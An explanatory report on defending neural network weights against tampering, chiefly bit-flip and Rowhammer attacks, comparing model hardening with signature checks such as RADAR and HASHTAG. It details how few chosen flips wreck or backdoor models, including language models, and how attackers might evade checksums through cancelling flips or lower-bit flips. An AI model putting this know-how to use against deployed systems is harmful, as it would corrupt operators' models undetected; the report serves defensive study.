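# Protecting neural network weights from tampering: hardening the model versus verifying its fingerprint

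## Weight attacks and the two families of defence

Training a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the network responds to any input. A deployed network keeps its weights in the memory of a phone, car or server, and the operator normally assumes that they stay unchanged after training. A weight attack is a deliberate change to these stored weights. A bit-flip attack is a weight attack that changes individual bits in memory, usually very few. A weight attack can leave the training data, program code and users' inputs unchanged, in which case a defence that inspects only those will not detect it.

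Defences fall into two families. Hardening changes the model so that altered weights do less harm or are harder to exploit, to help the model keep working despite the damage. Verification is meant to stop anyone from relying on altered weights. It detects changes by computing a signature, a short value derived from the weights or the model's behaviour, and comparing it with a trusted reference.

### How memory holds a weight, and why one bit can matter

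Training usually uses floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the rough size and a mantissa that holds the digits. To save memory and time, many operators then convert the weights to small integers, which produces a quantized model. In an INT8 model, each weight has 8 bits. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, use a simple version of this conversion. For each layer, they divide the largest weight by 127 to get a scale factor *s*, then divide every weight in the layer by *s* and round to the nearest integer. Memory holds the integers, and the processor multiplies each one by its layer's *s* when it needs the weight.

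Computers write signed integers in a format called two's complement, in which the top bit counts negatively. With bits *b*₇ down to *b*₀, an INT8 weight has the value

*w* = *s* × (−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + 32*b*₅ + 16*b*₄ + 8*b*₃ + 4*b*₂ + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀).

With a scale factor of 0.01, the code 5 (00000101 in bits) represents a weight of 0.05. Flipping the top bit changes the code to 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight becomes −1.23, which is negative and about 25 times larger in magnitude. Flipping the lowest bit instead changes the code from 5 to 4 and the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, which probably nobody would notice.

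The damage is limited, though, because with this scale factor no flip inside the integer can push the weight below −1.28 or above 1.27. Floating-point weights have no comparable limit. In the 16-bit format, turning the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 65,536, which would take 0.05 to about 3,276. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen floating-point weight could wreck an image classifier, and they concentrated on quantized models because these are harder to attack. The scale factor is still a weak point in quantized models, because changing it alters every weight in the layer.

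### What a few flips can achieve

An untargeted attack lowers a model's accuracy overall, while a targeted attack changes the output on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves other outputs nearly unchanged. An operator who monitors overall accuracy has a fair chance of noticing an untargeted attack but very little chance of noticing a targeted one. For example, a road-sign classifier that misreads one kind of sign could still pass a routine accuracy test.

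Rakin and colleagues introduced progressive bit search to find out how few bit flips an untargeted attack needs, and researchers now use it to test defences. The search uses the model's gradients to estimate which flips would raise the error most, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats the estimate on the altered model. In the team's best-known result, 13 flips cut the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18, a small image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, from 69.8% to 0.1%. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) describes this outcome as a random guess, which would score 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs.

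Smaller networks were no more resistant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Rakin and colleagues needed 7 to 17 flips across five runs to reduce an 8-bit ResNet-20 to roughly chance level, and 16 to 22 for the deeper ResNet-56. Cutting the ResNet-20 to 4 bits per weight did not help (7 to 12 flips). The search needs only a small batch of unlabelled sample inputs and the weights themselves, without which it cannot compute derivatives. These 2019 results come from models that are tiny by current standards, so they establish that the weakness exists but are little guide to how many flips a modern language model would take.

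Flips at random positions usually have little effect on accuracy. The same ResNet-18 that collapsed after 13 chosen flips lost less than one percentage point after 100 random ones. Most random flips miss the most significant bits, and one badly wrong weight among millions tends to have little effect on the output.

That finding has largely held up on newer models. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tests six convolutional networks (an older design common in image recognition) and four language models, all quantized. Up to 64 flips spread evenly over all parameter bits left the median accuracy of five of the convolutional networks virtually unchanged. The same flips reduced the language models to chance in at most 12.5% of runs, which is a low success rate for an attacker but not a negligible one. The sixth convolutional network, DS-CNN,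 fell to chance in 33.4% of runs.

Quantized models usually keep a small share of their parameters in a more precise format. DS-CNN is vulnerable to random flips because this share is unusually large, at 9.7% of its bits, compared with under 0.04% in the language models. When the random flips were confined to these high-precision parameters, all ten models became fragile. The convolutional networks dropped to chance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. An attacker can therefore do great damage without knowing any of the weights, and a defence that covers only the INT8 codes leaves the parameters most sensitive to random flips unprotected.

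### Evidence from real memory

Rakin and colleagues simulated their bit flips. The main reason to think someone could cause such flips in a running machine is Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing some memory rows flips bits in nearby rows. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) traces it to work by Kim and colleagues in 2014. The survey also notes that Rowhammer worries people more than faults induced with lasers or voltage changes because it does not require physical access to the hardware, as those generally do.

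For about a decade, Rowhammer demonstrations targeted the main memory of ordinary computers. Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack produced only 8 flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

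A single bit flip, however, could destroy a model's accuracy if it hit the right bit. The team tested five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.26% to below 0.1%, and the other four models suffered similar losses. Flips in the mantissa reduced accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The team made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model in memory between attempts, and reported the worst result. With one of the damaging flips, however, eight attempts were enough on average to cause near-total loss of accuracy.

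This is good evidence that the threat is practical, but weaker evidence that the thirteen-flip attack is. The classifiers held floating-point weights, where one flip can do unbounded harm. To flip thirteen specific bits of an INT8 model, an attacker needs memory that will flip in thirteen specific places, so eight flips in total would not be enough.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *GPUThor*, between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards of the same generation, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. They found none on the newer cards they tried with the same type of memory, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory used in data-centre accelerators. Large language models mostly run on HBM, so the result is most relevant to workstations and cheaper cloud machines. The demonstrated attacks aimed to take control of the machine, not to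 change model weights, but someone who controls the machine can presumably rewrite the weights without Rowhammer.

### Error-correcting memory, the layer beneath

Error-correcting memory (ECC) offers some protection before either family of defence is applied. It stores a few check bits alongside the data. On the workstation cards in these experiments, one check byte appears to protect every 16 bytes. The code can repair one flipped bit per block and can detect two but not repair them. Three or more may go undetected, or the hardware may "repair" the block to a different wrong value.

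ECC protects any data in memory, not only neural network weights. If it corrects a flipped bit, the model never reads the wrong weight, so neither a hardened model nor a signature check is needed for that flip. Lin and colleagues ran the GPUHammer tests with ECC switched off, and they expect that switching it on would have stopped the attack. They report that ECC takes up about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%, and that systems with this type of card leave it off by default.

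Lin and colleagues showed in 2026 that this protection is incomplete. Among the nearly 190,000 flips in their GPUThor tests, they found 387 cases of two flips in one block and 2 cases of three. With ECC on, their A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. An attack on accuracy then becomes an outage, which is still a failure, though one many operators would prefer. They also recorded a triple flip that got past ECC without raising an error. OSG (2026), a network of shared computing for research, warned its security contacts in August that ECC had stopped the earlier attacks but that GPUThor can overwhelm it.

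ECC still removes the great majority of flips, and an operator with a vulnerable card has little reason to leave it off. But it only protects against faults in the memory cells. If an attacker gains permission to change the weights through normal memory writes, the hardware computes new check bits for the false weights and detects no error. Defending against such changes requires hardening the model or verifying its weights.

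### How the 2023 survey draws the line

The division into two families comes from *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a survey that sorts defences by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Weight attacks belong to the deployment stage, when the defender has a quantized model on a device or platform. The survey calls hardening "model enhancement", meaning methods that increase the model's resistance to weight attacks. It calls verification "fingerprint verification", meaning methods that generate a signature of the model and check it to detect an attack.

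The survey places output code matching, Aegis and RREC under model enhancement. Output code matching represents the classes by overlapping strings of bits. Aegis lets different inputs leave the network at different layers. RREC scrambles the order of the bits and changes how they encode a weight. The survey's only example of fingerprint verification is DeepAttest, which compares a fingerprint embedded in the weights with a copy in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose code and data other software on the machine cannot change.

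Wu and colleagues list three hardening methods and only one verification method, mostly because of how their survey divides the field. They present these four as defences against targeted attacks and refer readers to a different survey for methods that detect any manipulation of the weights, targeted or untargeted. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* divides the field differently, into methods that raise the number of flips an attacker needs, methods that detect flips by conventional data checks such as comparing hashes, and methods that train a machine-learning model to detect them. Only the first group is hardening, so detection appears to be the larger family under this division.

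The word "fingerprint" can also cause confusion that "signature" avoids. In much of machine learning, a fingerprint is a way to prove who owns a model. The owner identifies or plants a distinctive trait in the model, and finding the same trait in a suspected copy is evidence of theft. This kind of fingerprint should survive changes to the weights, because a thief will try to remove it by retraining or compressing the model. A fingerprint for detecting tampering should instead fail to match when someone alters the weights, so a method that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other.

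The two families of defence differ in four ways, including coverage and overhead. Coverage means which changes to which parameters a defence detects or makes less harmful, and whether it works against targeted attacks as well as untargeted ones. Overhead can include retraining, lower accuracy on clean inputs, extra memory or slower inference.

The two defences also differ in what happens after an attack. A hardened model keeps answering with whatever accuracy it has left, and may give no sign that anything is wrong. Verification detects the change but does not repair it, so the system must then set the suspect weights to zero, reload a clean copy, or stop. Verification also leaves an exposure window, the time between a change to the weights and its detection, during which the model may act on altered weights.

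Finally, both kinds of defence can depend on what the attacker knows or can change. Progressive bit search needs the weights, so a hardening method may look strong in a test only because the attacker did not know how the defender had altered the model. A verification method can often be made public, but it needs a reference that the attacker cannot rewrite and, in some designs, a secret key.

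## The case for hardening the model

Supporters of hardening want to avoid the delay between tampering and detection that comes with verification, and the repair or shutdown that follows an alarm. A hardened model's protection is built into its weights or design, so it applies to every input and needs no alarm or clean copy. It also needs no reference signature, which an attacker could rewrite.

The case for hardening is strongest for systems that cannot pause. If tampered weights make a car misread a road sign, detecting the error a second later does little good. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) also object in *ObfusBFA* that checking weights while the model runs adds delay, which they consider impractical for applications with strict time limits.

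Hardening raises the number of flips an attacker needs but does not prevent flips, so its value depends on how many the attacker can produce. GPUHammer produced eight, so an attack that needed ten was already beyond it, and raising the requirement to fifty would have made little difference. GPUThor produced tens of thousands per gigabyte, so the same increase may only inconvenience an attacker, although the flips must still be in the right places. Hardening helps most against attackers who can produce more flips than GPUHammer but fewer than GPUThor.

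### Making each flip do less damage

An INT8 weight is fragile mainly because flipping its top bit changes its value so much. To do without a top bit, He et al. proposed binarization-aware training, which restricts the weights in a layer to two values, one positive and one negative, of equal size. Memory then needs only one bit per weight to record the sign.

A network cannot easily learn by jumping between two values, so training usually keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. The network computes its output from the signs, but training makes small corrections to the copies, and a sign changes only when enough corrections push its copy across zero. After training, the developer discards the copies and deploys the signs and the shared size for each layer.

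Suppose a binary weight can be either 0.05 or −0.05. Flipping its stored bit changes the weight by 0.10. In an INT8 layer with a scale factor of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 × 0.01 = 1.28, almost 13 times as much. An attacker also can't choose a more harmful bit within a binary weight, although some weights still matter more than others. As Yan and colleagues note, the method converts only part of the model's parameters to binary form, so the rest remain as exposed as before.

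Restricting each layer to two values usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so He and colleagues also offered a gentler version called piecewise clustering. The weights keep their eight bits, but training adds a penalty, scaled by a coefficient, that draws the positive weights in each layer toward one value and the negative weights toward another. The reason for separating them, according to *ZeBRA* (2021), is that bit-flip attacks tend to pick small weights and flip their top bits, for example turning a stored 0 into −128. With the penalty, the weights form two humps instead of a bell curve around zero, leaving few small weights.

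The arithmetic of quantization suggests another reason this should help. The largest weight in a layer sets the scale factor, so a top-bit flip moves any weight in that layer by 128/127 of the largest one. If a typical weight is 0.05 and the largest is 1.27, the flip moves a weight by 1.28, about 25 times the typical size. If training shrinks the largest weight to 0.10, the same flip moves a weight by only about 0.10, as in the binary example.

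He and colleagues tested their defences on CIFAR-10 by counting the flips needed to push accuracy below 11%, which is close to chance. The defences multiplied the number of effective flips needed by 19.3 on ResNet-20 and by 480.1 on VGG-11, a much larger network. Unprotected 8-bit ResNet-20 models have fallen to about chance after 7 to 28 flips in different experiments, so a 19.3-fold increase would mean about 135 to 540 flips. That would seriously hinder an attacker with only a handful of usable flips.

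Weight reconstruction, which Jingtao Li and colleagues published in 2020, limits the damage after a bit has flipped. Yan and colleagues summarize it as minimizing the change to the weights or spreading it out. For example, spreading an error of 1.28 evenly over 16 weights would leave each off by 0.08. A network can probably tolerate sixteen small errors better than one large one, because the weights multiply different inputs and some of the errors cancel. An attacker who knew how the errors spread could presumably concentrate several flips where their effects would add up.

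### Later attacks on binary and clustered models

The multiples of 19.3 and 480.1 came from an untargeted attack. *T-BFA* (2020), by most of the same researchers, tested the same defences against targeted attacks. One sends every input to a single class. Another sends all images of one class to a different class, and a stealthy version does the same while trying to keep the model's other answers correct. The table gives the average number of flips each attack needed on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

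| Model | Every input to one class | One class to another | One class to another, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit with piecewise clustering | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

Each attack succeeded on more than 97% of the images it aimed to redirect. Piecewise clustering barely slowed the attack that sends everything to one class, and the plain one-class attack needed fewer flips against the clustered model than against the ordinary one. Binarization raised the number of flips needed by a factor of roughly four to seven.

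These results also weaken the original claim about untargeted attacks. Sending every CIFAR-10 image to one class leaves accuracy at 10%, which achieves an untargeted attacker's goal. About 36 bit flips therefore reduce a binary ResNet-20 to chance, far fewer than the hundreds that He and colleagues' result would suggest. Much of the apparent protection came from using an attack that was inefficient against these models.

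Reducing weights to 2 bits gave a similar benefit to reducing them to one bit, but reducing them to 4 bits did not. On ResNet-20, *T-BFA* needed 6.0 bit flips to send everything to one class with 8-bit weights, 4.4 with 4-bit and 37.6 with 2-bit. An operator who compresses a model to 4 bits to save memory should not expect the compression to provide any protection.

Other teams also found that attacks could defeat piecewise clustering. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) presents an attack, TA-LBF, that aims to change the model's output on chosen inputs with as few bit flips as possible. Clustering increased the number of flips needed by every attack in the paper's comparison. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), an extension of that work, still reported 100% success against clustered models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.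 Doubling the network's width also increased the number of flips needed, but by less than clustering did.

Keeping sample data from the attacker would not have made clustering effective either. The attack in *ZeBRA* needs no real data, and it outperformed progressive bit search on clustered ResNet-20 models at various precisions and penalty strengths. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that the attacker adds to an image. Clustering did not protect a ResNet-32 from the loss of accuracy or the targeted errors.

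Binarization prevented the attack in the backdoor experiment, mostly because it shrinks the model rather than because of the size of each flip. The attack can change no more bits than the model has pages of memory, and a binary model takes up far fewer pages. That left 65 flips, which were not enough to plant the backdoor. The paper warns that binary networks may still be vulnerable to attacks without this limit, so the result does not contradict the 16 to 36 flips in *T-BFA*.

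Rakin (2022) reviewed these results in a doctoral thesis, *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation*. Although he had helped develop binarization-aware training as a defence, he concluded that an attack requiring 36 flips is still practical on real memory, and that none of the methods he examined made models significantly more robust.

Rakin also tested training a network on disturbed weights so that it learns to tolerate them. With two methods of this kind, a targeted attack needed only one or two more bit flips to succeed. Training on disturbed inputs, a common defence against manipulated images, made the model more vulnerable to weight attacks.

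He suggests several reasons for the failure. A network has far more weights than inputs, so there are many more ways to disturb the weights. The disturbances are also much larger. Defences against manipulated images usually assume that each pixel changes only slightly, whereas flipping the top bit of 127 turns it into −1. The weights also change throughout training, and the most harmful flips change with them, so the network can't be trained against a fixed set of flips.

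### Hiding which bits matter

The attacks above work because the attacker knows what each flip will do. RREC and ObfusBFA aim to make the effect of a carefully chosen flip unpredictable.

RREC, which Liang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, stores the bits of a weight in a randomly rotated order. For example, with a scale factor of 0.01, the code 5, or 00000101, represents 0.05. RREC might rotate it three places to the left and store 00101000. If an attacker flips the top stored bit, the stored code becomes 10101000, which the processor rotates back to 00010101, or 21, before use. The weight changes by 0.16, one-eighth of the change the attacker expected.

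If all eight rotations are equally likely, a flip at a given stored position has a one-in-eight chance of hitting the real top bit. The average change is 255/8 = 31.875 steps of the scale factor, or about 0.32 in this example, compared with 1.28 for a certain hit. RREC combines the rotation with nonlinear quantization, in which the codes represent unevenly spaced values. The effect of a flip then depends on the rest of the code as well as on the bit's position. (This rotation of bits is a different operation from the matrix rotations that some newer defences apply to language models.)

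Yan and colleagues compare RREC with other defences on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and report that it makes an untargeted attack need 1,452% more rounds, or about 15 times as many. They relied on published figures because the code for some of the methods was unavailable, so this figure probably comes from RREC's own paper. Wu and colleagues' survey lists RREC as a defence against targeted attacks, but a result for an untargeted attack is weak evidence of how well RREC resists targeted ones.

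RREC's protection depends on keeping the rotations secret. An attacker who can read both the stored bits and the rotations can undo the scrambling and choose flips as before. An attacker who knows only the method could spread the flips over more weights and expect about one in eight to hit a top bit. By this rough estimate, rotation alone means an attack needs about eight times as many flips, which is useful but would not stop an attacker who can make that many.

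ObfusBFA moves a model's weights to different places in memory without changing their values. The defender first uses gradients to find the weights whose change would affect the model most. The defender then adds parts that don't affect its output, which can be layers that pass their input through unchanged or neurons with weights and biases of zero. These push the real weights to new addresses. The defender then repeats the search. If any address is on both the old and new lists of sensitive addresses, the defender draws another random arrangement.

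In language models, Yan and colleagues add dummy neurons to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They leave the attention layers unchanged so that the model can still reuse intermediate results as it generates text. The method needs neither retraining nor the original training data, so it is much easier than binarization or clustering to apply to a model already in use.

The tests covered four networks from the ResNet family and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. In an untargeted attack, 10 bit flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the protected model stayed at 75.85%. The smaller ResNet-20 fell from 85.36% to 82.53% after 30 flips with protection, compared with 11.46% without it. With 156 flips, the protected ResNet-50 fell to 69.45%.

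The targeted attacks mostly failed as well. The attack from *T-BFA* succeeded at least 99.67% of the time on every unprotected network. ObfusBFA cut its success rate to between 0.11% and 10.43% on four of the networks and to 21.4% on ResNet-32. The success rate of TA-LBF fell from 100% to at most 2.7%, and that of OneFlip, which plants a backdoor by changing a single bit, fell from 100% to zero.

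ObfusBFA is also the only one of these methods with language-model results in this report. Yan and colleagues tested it on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-2-7B against BitHydra, an attack that makes a language model more expensive to run. BitHydra's success rate fell from at least 97.1% to zero on all three. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and members of the same team designed BitHydra, so an independent test on a current model would be more convincing.

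Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who has the original weights and training data and knows how ObfusBFA works, but does not know the random arrangement and cannot read the protected model. To simulate an informed attack, the researchers flipped extra bits up to 11 positions on either side of each address that had been sensitive in the original model. Accuracy fell most on a ResNet-32, from 84.38% to 75.05%. The highest success rate for a targeted attack was 22.9%.

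This is a weak test against an informed attacker. A dummy layer with 16 channels contains 16 × 16 = 256 weights, so even one shifts the weights after it well beyond a window of 11 positions. An attacker who understood the method would try to learn the new arrangement instead of searching near the old positions. If the attacker succeeded, ObfusBFA would offer no protection, because the sensitive weights are just as sensitive at their new addresses.

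The main uncertainty is therefore whether an attacker could learn the arrangement. Yan and colleagues argue that attacks which infer a model from its hardware activity are too coarse to reveal individual bits, and their own attempt recovered the relevant information with only 0.7% accuracy. But Rakin describes an attack that recovers part of a model's weights, bit by bit, from a computer's main memory. One of his experiments used bits collected over 4,000 rounds, so the process may be slow. Yan and colleagues suggest drawing a new arrangement about every ten minutes, which might be often enough to make the stolen information useless.

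The misdirected flips may also not be fully random. The dummy parts consist of whole weights, so a flip aimed at one weight's top bit should usually land on the top bit of another. That is worse than a flip at a random position, especially in floating-point models, where a single exponent flip can ruin a classifier. Even fully random flips occasionally reduced language models to chance-level performance in the 2026 tests on quantized networks.

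### Making the output depend less on any one place

Attackers who want to change one kind of answer tend to target the end of the network. In *T-BFA*, every bit that the stealthy attack selected in ResNet-20 and VGG-11 was in the last layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a score for each class. More than 90% of the flips that sent all inputs to one class were also in that layer. Output code matching and Aegis both try to make this layer less useful to attack.

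An ordinary classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the highest score. The weights leading to the "stop sign" output affect only that score, so an attacker can raise or lower it without changing the others. Output code matching gives each class a string of bits and trains the network to produce the right string. According to Wu and colleagues, the strings overlap, so several classes depend on the same output.

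Suppose the code for a stop sign is 1100, for a yield sign 1010, for a speed limit 0110 and for no entry 0101. To turn stop signs into yield signs, an attacker has to push the second output down and the third up. But speed-limit and no-entry signs also need the second output to be 1. If the attacker pushes that output down for every image, the model starts to misread those signs too, and the operator is more likely to notice. The overlap mainly makes a targeted attack harder to hide. There is less reason to expect it to protect against an untargeted attacker, who doesn't mind damaging several classes at once.

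An informed attacker could also leave the last layer unchanged and alter the signals that reach it. When *T-BFA* made the last layer of an ordinary network impossible to change, all three types of attack still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips. The experiment did not use overlapping codes, so it is only indirect evidence about output code matching, but it does show that flipping bits in the earlier layers can be enough for a targeted attack.

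Aegis reduces a network's dependence on its last layer. The defender attaches small extra classifiers to the hidden layers, and each input exits at one of them or continues to the end of the network. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (2024), a student project at the University of Toronto, describes a second component, in which the defender simulates bit flips while fine-tuning the extra classifiers so that they become more robust to altered weights.

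Networks with early exits existed before Aegis, mostly to save computing time on easy inputs. They are hard to use as a defence because most inputs leave through the same few exits, and an attacker can concentrate on those. Aegis chooses exits at random to spread inputs evenly across them. If a network has six equally likely exits and an attacker corrupts one, only about a sixth of the affected inputs will get the wrong answer. To control nearly all of them, the attacker has to corrupt all six exits, which can take up to six times as many bit flips.

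*Aegis* (2023) tests this against attackers who know the design. The attacks were adapted versions of TA-LBF and TBT, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. They altered the last layer of every extra classifier as well as that of the main network. Aegis resisted them better than SDN, an earlier early-exit design in which most inputs still left through a few fixed exits. According to the paper, this is because spreading inputs evenly across the exits forces the attacker to flip more bits. If so, an attacker who can flip more bits could presumably still succeed.

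Yan and colleagues later compared Aegis with other defences on a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. One of these, RA-BNN, binarizes the signals that pass between layers as well as the weights. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The figures for an unprotected network come from their separate tests of ObfusBFA.

| Defence | TBT | TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.78% | 100% |
| Binarization | 94.8% | 100% |
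| RA-BNN | 74.5% | 100% |
| Aegis | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| ObfusBFA | 8.11% | 1.9% |

Binarization did nothing to stop TA-LBF, and TBT succeeded more often against the binary network than against the unprotected one. *Aegis* likewise describes binarization as making models more vulnerable to targeted attacks. *T-BFA* is more favorable, reporting that attacks on binarized models needed several times as many bit flips. Part of the difference may be that the experiments in *Aegis* began with a limit of 50 flips, and an attack that needs 16 or 17 flips instead of 4 is still well within that limit.

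Aegis and ObfusBFA clearly did better, but the comparison is not independent, because Qiu and Zhang worked on both methods. The table also leaves out the adapted attacks. An attacker could also target the early layers that all of Aegis's exits share, since one flip there can affect every exit. Aegis's training with simulated flips is the part of its design most likely to help against this, but in Rakin's experiments with disturbed weights, a similar idea raised the number of flips an attacker needed by only one or two.

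## The case for verifying a signature

A signature check can leave the trained weights unchanged, so the model keeps its accuracy. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) object in *HASHTAG* that hardening often lowers accuracy and still does not detect an attack.

A check that reads the weights works the same way whatever the attacker intends, because a bit flip that ruins every answer and one that only makes the model misread stop signs both change what is in memory. The operator also learns of the attack when the check fails, whereas an attack on a hardened model may go unnoticed.

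A signature's protection is also easier to calculate. Several of the hardening methods proved less protective once researchers tried a better attack. A signature's chance of missing a change depends mostly on how the signature is computed. If an 8-bit signature behaves randomly, altered weights have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the old value, no matter how the attacker chose which bits to flip. This holds only while the attacker cannot work out the signature and choose changes that preserve it.

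Operators already compare hashes when they download a file, and the same check would detect almost any change to a model. But a check at loading time can't detect bits flipped later, and repeating it over the whole model for every input takes time. Most of the designs below reduce this work by using a very short signature, reading only some of the weights, or testing the model's answers instead, but each of these methods can miss some changes.

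### RADAR: keyed sums over groups of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed their check around the bits chosen by progressive bit search, which three of them had invented. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers, with 10 flips per run. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18. Most of the chosen weights were small, with integer codes between −32 and 32, and were scattered across the network. A check that uses little computation can therefore concentrate on top bits.

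RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups and adds up the integer codes in each group. From the sum *M*, it keeps only two bits:

*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Suppose a group adds up to 300. Dividing by 256 and rounding down gives 1, which is odd, so *S*_A is 1. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives 2, which is even, so *S*_B is 0 and the signature is (1,0). If an attacker flips the top bit of a positive weight, the weight falls by 128 and the sum falls to 172. The signature becomes (0,1), which no longer matches the reference.

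Any odd number of top-bit flips in a group changes *S*_B. Two flips in the same direction change *S*_A but not *S*_B. For example, turning two positive weights negative lowers the sum from 300 to 44, and the signature becomes (0,0). RADAR misses two flips in opposite directions, because one weight falls by 128, the other rises by 128, and the sum stays at 300. It would also miss four flips in the same direction, because the signature repeats every time the sum moves by 512.

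An attacker who knew the groups could add cancelling flips on purpose. To make this harder, RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer, which decides whether each weight is added to the sum or subtracted from it. If the key adds the weight that changed by −128 and subtracts the one that changed by +128, the sum falls by 256 and *S*_A changes. The attacker doesn't know which weights the key treats alike, so a deliberate pair should fail to cancel about half the time.

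RADAR also interleaves the weights, forming each group from weights a fixed distance apart instead of from neighbours. In the team's example, one group holds weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The distance is secret and can differ from layer to layer. An attacker who wants two flips to cancel must place them in the same group, but in a layer with thousands of groups, a guess will usually put them in different groups. Each is then the only flip in its group and changes *S*_B.

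RADAR's signature is still much weaker than a message authentication code (MAC), a signature made with a secret key, which an attacker can forge only by guessing. With only two bits per signature, an altered group can too easily match by chance. RADAR's protection comes from having many groups and from keeping the key, the distance and the reference signatures in on-chip memory, which the team assumes an attacker cannot reach.

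The processor runs the check whenever it fetches weights from main memory, before using them. Weights that fail the check never enter the calculation, which answers much of the complaint that verification comes too late. The timing also matters for security. Jingtao Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker got around periodic checks by flipping bits while the model was running.

With interleaving, RADAR detected about 95% of flips on ResNet-18, even in large groups. Without interleaving, detection on ResNet-20 fell to around 70% for groups of 64. Most of the misses on ResNet-18 were probably flips below the top bit, which made up 8.7% of all flips. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the group's sum by 64, which changes the signature only about half the time. Unaltered weights always give the same sums, so there should be no false alarms.

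The check misses about one flip in twenty, but it misses a smaller share of attacks that flip several bits, because a single mismatch raises the alarm. The team also simulated a layer of 512 weights a million times, with ten random top-bit flips each time. The check missed the attack about once in 100,000 rounds with groups of 32 and about once in a million with groups of 16, although a million rounds is too few to measure the smaller rate well.

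When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. If a flip has turned 5 into −123, replacing that value with 0 leaves an error of 5 instead of 128. The other weights in the group are also lost, but most were already close to zero. The table shows accuracy after 10 flips, with interleaving.

| Model | Weights per group | Before the attack | After 10 flips | After zeroing |
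|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69% for ResNet-18, but its detailed results do not support that figure. Zeroing ten groups of 512 weights removes at most 5,120 of the model's roughly 11.6 million, yet accuracy stays nine points below normal. Some of that loss probably comes from flips that RADAR missed and left in the model. Reloading a clean copy would restore full accuracy but takes longer.

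Jingtao Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the model has a checksum but don't know the key or the interleaving. One attacker added ten more flips in directions meant to cancel the original ten. This sharply reduced detection on ResNet-20 without interleaving, but detection stayed close to its usual level when interleaving was used.

An attacker can also avoid the top bits, but on ResNet-20 it took about 30 flips of the second-highest bit to do as much damage as 10 top-bit flips. A third signature bit, ⌊*M*/64⌋ mod 2, detects second-highest-bit flips. The attacker could presumably move to even lower bits, with still more flips. RADAR's sums cover only the 8-bit weights, so scale factors and other high-precision parameters need a separate check.

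### HASHTAG: hashes of the most sensitive layers

A sum can hide changes that cancel. HASHTAG instead uses a Pearson hash, which depends on every bit of every weight it reads. The defender first makes a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The hash then works through the layer one weight at a time:

*h*ₙ = *T*(*h*ₙ₋₁ XOR *x*ₙ).

Here *x*ₙ is the next 8-bit weight and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the running value. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The running value after the last weight is the layer's signature.

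Suppose the running value is 12 (00001100) and the next weight is 5 (00000101). XOR gives 9 (00001001), so the new running value is the number at position 9 in the table. If an attacker flips the weight's top bit, XOR gives 137 (10001001) instead. No number appears twice in the table, so positions 9 and 137 hold different numbers. If the rest of the layer is unchanged, the two running values stay different at every later step. HASHTAG therefore always detects a change to a single weight in a layer it hashes, whether the attacker alters one bit or all eight.

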